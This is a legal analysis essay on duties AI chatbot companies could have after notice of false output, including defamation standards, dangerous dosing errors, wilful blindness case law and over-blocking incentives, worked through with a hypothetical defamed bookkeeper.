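The lack of retesting is the most serious gap. A company could fix only the reported prompt and say it had complied, while the model kept repeating the accusation in response to other prompts. The James Madison Institute's condition makes this more likely because it requires the exact prompt and output. A better rule would treat the prompt as evidence and apply the duty to the underlying claim, however the model words it.

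A requirement to reply would also make the other duties easier to enforce. Without one, a complainant can't tell whether the company rejected her evidence, tried a repair that failed or never read the letter. She would have to sue to find out, and Goldberg's analysis suggests that few people in her position would recover enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires platforms to give reasons and offer a free internal complaint process, so an AI company could use a similar procedure.

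### Falsehoods that defame nobody

Suppose a chatbot recommends a dose of a children's painkiller that is ten times too high, and a pharmacist reports it. The answer could kill a child, but defamation law doesn't apply because the answer harms nobody's reputation.

American law is unclear about errors that could cause injury. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Other Torts (Besides Libel) and Liability for AI Companies* discusses a 1991 case in which a federal appeals court rejected negligence and product liability claims against the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia, partly because of the First Amendment. The book allegedly contained misleading information about the most deadly species. The court left open the possibility of liability for intentional or malicious misrepresentation. Volokh suggests that if the law punishes knowing falsehoods likely to cause injury, a company could be liable for refusing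 to block one after being notified of it.

Purnell would generally rely on better products and consumer choice to deal with bad advice. He worries that companies would have to anticipate readers who take a joke literally. That concern is fair for satire or vague health tips, but a numerical dose given in reply to a parent's question is a statement of fact. Jane Bambauer points out in the *Journal of Free Speech Law* that people have always given one another wrong information on a very large scale. A duty to fix every reported error would therefore be unmanageable, and the law would need to limit the duty to specific falsehoods that could cause serious injury.

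Within that limit, the case for a duty is at least as strong as it is for defamation. The developer can often check the correct dose against the official label, so it doesn't have to rely on a complainant with a personal interest in the answer. Anyone should be able to report the error, because the parents who read it may not know it is wrong. The developer can also warn deployers publicly without spreading an accusation about anyone. The deadline should be hours rather than weeks, because another parent could ask the same question that evening.

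Medical errors need a different response. A correct dose can depend on a patient's age, weight and kidney function, so the same answer may be right for one person and dangerous for another. The company would need a pharmacist or doctor to check both the complaint and the fix. Blocking the answer may also be a poor long-term solution, because a parent who gets no dose might guess. The system should give the correct dose from a verified source or direct the parent to a pharmacist.

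New York's S5668 treats bodily harm more strictly than financial loss. The company could not disclaim liability for bodily harm to the user or anyone else, including the child in this example, and would have no 30-day period to escape liability. Another New York bill, S7263, would prohibit chatbots from giving advice that would be a crime if an unlicensed person gave it. PPC Land's *New York's chatbot liability bill reaches Senate floor, threatening AI providers* explains that this bill also places liability on the company that runs the chatbot and excludes developers that license their technology to it. Excluding developers is a mistake if the wrong dose comes from the model's weights, because other companies that use the same model may give it too. Only the developer can correct the weights for all of them, so a report should reach the developer as well.

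## One report under different knowledge standards

The proposals for a duty after notice differ in what they assume a company must know before it is at fault. An invented case makes the consequences easier to compare.

Nora Pell is a bookkeeper for several village shops and has no criminal convictions. On day 0, a chatbot tells one of her clients that she is a convicted fraudster. On day 5, she emails the company that trains the model and runs the chatbot: "Your AI is telling lies about me." On day 10, she sends a precise notice with the prompt, the answer and court records showing that the fraud case in the answer ended in another person's conviction. On day 20, the company blocks the exact prompt she reported. On day 45, a second client words the question differently, gets the same accusation and stops using her services.

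Suppose both clients believed the answer and Pell can prove her losses, so only fault is in dispute. The table shows the company's likely position if the model repeats the accusation on or just after each date. The last column applies the German rule for search links, which requires a company to act only once a notice makes the violation obvious.

| Date | Strict liability | Negligence | Actual malice | Obvious violations only |
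|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0: first false answer | Liable | Probably not at fault | Not at fault | Not at fault |
| Day 5: vague complaint | Liable | At fault if it ignores her | Not at fault | Not at fault |
| Day 10: precise notice | Liable | Has a reasonable time to act | Has a short time to act once the right people know | Must act promptly |
| Day 20: exact prompt blocked | Liable | Probably at fault, because the fix is too narrow | Depends on what staff believed about the fix | Has dealt with the reported answer |
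| Day 45: reworded prompt | Liable | At fault | Arguable | At fault only if the duty covers similar answers |

### The bookkeeper and the mayor

Under strict liability, the company pays for both clients' answers, and the block helps it only by reducing the number of false answers. American law mostly rules out this standard. The Volokh Conspiracy notes that it could in theory still apply to statements on purely private matters, but that almost every state requires negligence even there.

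Negligence depends on what the company could reasonably have done by each date. On day 0, Pell would need evidence that some precaution would have prevented the answer, and Mark Walters lacked such evidence. On day 5, a careful company would ask her what the chatbot had said. It could also ask the chatbot about her a few dozen times, which costs almost nothing. Ten days is probably a reasonable time to check court records, though perhaps too long to leave a serious accusation unfiltered.

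The company's clearest mistake was its fix on day 20, since every developer knows that people word questions differently. If 5% of reworded questions still produced the accusation, 60 varied test questions would have had a 95% chance of exposing the problem. When the second client's question revealed the fault on day 45, it was 25 days old.

The obvious-violations rule and negligence lead to the same result on day 10 only because Pell's records are so clear. Suppose instead that a court had convicted her on two charges and an appeal court had later overturned one of the convictions. A company might need a lawyer to work out whether "convicted fraudster" was still true. Negligence could require the company to consult one, while the German rule for links would probably let it wait for a court to decide.

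If Pell were a mayor, an American court would apply only the standard in the actual malice column. She would have no claim for the answer on day 0. Her best claim might be for the days before the block. If the employee in charge of the output filter confirmed on day 11 that the accusation was false, and could have stopped it within a day, nine more days of repetition would be hard to excuse.

The mayor would find it harder to sue over the answer on day 45. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that even an extreme departure from professional standards doesn't by itself prove actual malice. She therefore couldn't prove it just by showing that the fix was so poor that no other developer would have used it. Outside the United States, strict liability and the obvious-violations rule would apply to her much as they did to the bookkeeper.

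### Whether knowing one answer means knowing its variants

Copyright law suggests a narrow view of what the company knew on day 45. Henderson and colleagues cite two appeal court decisions, from 2012 and 2013, which held that video websites had to know of specific infringements, not just that users post infringing videos. By analogy, a company that knows about one false answer would not be treated as knowing about the next.

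The analogy is weak for rewordings. A notice about one video doesn't show whether a different user's video infringes copyright, but Pell's court records disprove the accusation however the model words it. A sensible test would be whether the evidence in the notice also disproves the variant. The records she sent also disprove "Pell went to prison for that fraud". They don't disprove "Pell forged cheques in another town" unless she also sent a full criminal record check, and no court record could disprove "a shop sacked Pell for stealing".

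Even under this test, the company may have known that the accusation was false without knowing that the model would repeat it. An engineer might honestly believe that the block on day 20 had solved the problem. Courts have rarely had to separate these two kinds of knowledge in libel cases, because a newspaper that prints a story knows it is printing it. Pell could reply that section 577 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* treats negligent as well as intentional communication as publication. On that view, actual malice concerns only whether the company knew the accusation was false, and carelessness in letting the model repeat it would be enough for publication. The company would answer that this makes it liable for knowing falsehood when it had only done a poor job of correcting one.

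Under the notice-and-blocking proposal on The Volokh Conspiracy, the company would avoid liability only if it had taken reasonable steps to block the accusation, and blocking one prompt wouldn't be enough. The second client asked an ordinary question about whether Pell was honest, so the company couldn't claim that the client had used an elaborate trick to get past its filter.

### When software reads the complaint first

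Suppose Pell's day 10 notice goes first to a language model that sorts the company's mail. The model compares her records with the answer, rates the accusation as almost certainly false and puts the notice in a queue. No employee opens it until day 19.

Under negligence, the delay does not automatically protect the company, because the test is what a reasonable company would have learned from a notice it had received. The obvious-violations rule should work the same way, since waiting in a queue does not make the notice less clear. Under actual malice, the nine days may matter a great deal. Henderson and colleagues point out that AI has no state of mind for a court to find. If only a person can know that the accusation is false, the company's knowledge begins on day 19, and a slower queue would protect it for longer.

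In *The 'New' Willful Blindness Doctrine After Global-Tech*, Savage and McCrary (2012) describe prosecutors' growing use of a "collective knowledge" doctrine, which adds together what different employees know. Suppose a support worker has read Pell's records, while an engineer who has never heard of them knows that reworded questions get past the block. Together they know everything a plaintiff would need to show. Libel law's "brought home" rule, which Adams applied in Robert Starbuck's case, doesn't let a plaintiff combine their knowledge.

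The rule depends on what a responsible person knew, so it is hard to apply when a company has software police its answers and then argues that no such person knew anything. A court could instead look at whoever set up the software. A manager who reads a daily list of accusations that the sorting model has rated as false knows what is on it. If she told the model never to send her such a list, her reasons matter. No court appears to have decided a case like this.

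### Avoiding knowledge on purpose

A company might go further and arrange not to find out. The law calls this wilful blindness and treats it as equivalent to knowledge. In 1899, the Supreme Court considered a law against wilfully certifying cheques that a customer's account couldn't cover. It said that a bank officer would break the law if he purposely kept himself ignorant of whether the customer had the money.

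The leading modern account is the US Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). SEB had a US patent on a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech, agreed to supply fryers to the American company Sunbeam. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer abroad, where products usually carry no US patent markings, and copied everything except its appearance. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but didn't tell him that it had copied SEB's design. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and wrote that the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found.

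SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe its patent, which requires knowledge. A lower court had accepted "deliberate indifference" to a known risk as enough. The Supreme Court rejected that test but upheld the verdict against Pentalpha by eight votes to one, because the evidence met two stricter requirements:

1. The defendant believed that there was a high probability that the fact existed.
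2. It took deliberate action to avoid learning of it.

Pentalpha's chief executive held US patents, knew why a foreign fryer would lack markings, and had kept the lawyer uninformed. The Court distinguished such a defendant from a reckless one, who merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and from a negligent one, who should have known of the risk but didn't.

An AI company with 5,000 unread reports and too few staff would probably be negligent, but a backlog isn't a deliberate attempt to avoid the facts. The result could change if an internal audit found that 80% of reports about criminal convictions were correct, and managers then had the system delete such reports unread. The managers would have believed that each of those reports was probably right and acted to avoid reading it. A company could also repeat Pentalpha's mistake by hiring an outside tester to look for false accusations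 without giving her the complaints it had received.

Making reports hard to send is more ambiguous. A form that requires proof of identity creates work for honest complainants, but it also keeps out impostors. Pell would need evidence that the company made the form difficult in order to receive fewer valid complaints, such as an email saying so. Without it, a bad form looks more like negligence.

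### How far wilful blindness reaches into libel

Actual malice includes recklessness, but libel law defines recklessness so narrowly that a libel plaintiff may not need to prove much less than SEB did. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), a candidate for office in Louisiana read out on television a union member's false claim that money had passed from a union leader to a deputy sheriff, without checking it with people at the union office who might have known the facts. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this wasn't reckless, because the plaintiff must show that the speaker "in fact entertained serious doubts" about the truth of the claim.

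The Court acknowledged the objection that its test "puts a premium on ignorance" and encourages irresponsible publishers not to ask questions. It accepted this drawback because it thought a duty of ordinary care would make people censor themselves about public officials. Justice Fortas dissented and would have required the candidate to make a good-faith check. The majority also said that a speaker's claim of good faith is unlikely to persuade a court if he invented the story, if it is wildly improbable, or if he had obvious reasons to doubt his source. An employee who has received a precise notice has such a reason to doubt the model.

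In *Harte-Hanks* (1989), the Supreme Court went further. It repeated that failing to investigate isn't enough, but distinguished that from "the purposeful avoidance of the truth." An Ohio newspaper that supported a sitting judge had published a witness's claim that his challenger, Daniel Connaughton, offered her and her sister jobs and a trip to Florida. Connaughton and five other witnesses denied her charges before publication. He gave the newspaper a taped interview with the sister, but nobody there listened to it or spoke to her. The editorial director said he had expected to learn nothing new from the tapes. The jury didn't believe him and awarded Connaughton $200,000, mostly in punitive damages, and the Court upheld the award.

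A California appeal court applied similar reasoning in *Collins v. Waters*, the 2023 case about the disputed military discharge. According to Justia's *Collins v. Waters*, the candidate still said years later that she didn't know the truth. In a modification published by California Courts, the court later added to its opinion that the inference of wilful blindness "could amount to clear and convincing evidence" of actual malice if a jury accepted it. The ruling came at an early stage, when the court had to accept the plaintiff's evidence.

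Other courts have been less willing to infer deliberate avoidance. In Dongguk University's case against Yale, someone at Yale had expressed scepticism about a fax but never checked whether it was authentic. Virginia Defamation Lawyer's *Reliance on Responsible Source Negates Actual Malice* explains that this might have shown negligence, but the court found no evidence of serious doubts about the statements or of a deliberate decision to avoid the truth.

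These cases would help Mayor Pell if a responsible employee read her notice and refused to open the court records, but much less if nobody opened the notice. The Ohio newspaper knew what its story said, who denied it and where the tapes were. A company that deletes complaints unread may never learn of Pell, so its staff can hardly have doubts about her supposed conviction. A court could extend wilful blindness to a policy of deleting complaints, but none of these decisions goes that far. Until one does, complainants can put the accusation and the proof in the subject line, where someone who only sorts the mail will see them.

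### What each standard rewards

Strict liability gives a company the strongest reason to test before release, because the company pays for the first false answer as well as later ones. Testing what a model says about every bookkeeper in the country would be very expensive. Training it to say it doesn't know much about private people would be cheaper. That would protect Pell, but it would also hide a builder's real fraud conviction. Since the company would be liable whether or not it knew about a false answer, it would want to read reports that help it stop further claims.

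A negligence standard also encourages companies to test, especially in ways they can later describe to a jury. It gives them a reason to read reports, because "should have known" covers a report left unread in a queue. But a company can't be sure in advance what a jury will consider reasonable, so it may test or block more than the law requires.

Under the actual malice standard, a company has little legal reason to look for falsehoods about public figures before release. It has a strong reason to act once an employee whose knowledge counts legally has read a convincing notice, so it also has a reason to keep notices from that employee. Henderson and colleagues think a broader doctrine of wilful blindness would reduce this problem. They see a similar problem in section 230, under which companies that "put their head in the sand" may keep an immunity that they would lose by improving their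 models' answers.

The obvious-violations rule encourages companies to read reports but leaves most of the work to the complainant. A company has no reason to test before a notice arrives or to investigate a doubtful one. If its duty covers only the reported answer, it also has no reason to look for variants. The advantage is that the company can leave disputed statements alone without risking liability.

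Any standard that makes ignoring a report expensive can also lead companies to block too much. Suppose a company thinks 30% of the reports it receives are right. Ignoring one that is right would cost it $20,000 in damages, checking a report takes $15 of an employee's time, and blocking a statement costs $1 in lost usefulness.

- Ignoring a report costs $6,000 on average.
- Checking it, and blocking the statement only if the report is right, costs $15.30.
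- Blocking the statement without checking costs $1.

The company will therefore block everything that people report. A penalty of about $21 for each true statement it blocked would make checking the cheapest choice. But the company would pay only if somebody noticed the missing statement. If only one wrongful block in a hundred came to light, the penalty would have to be about $2,000.
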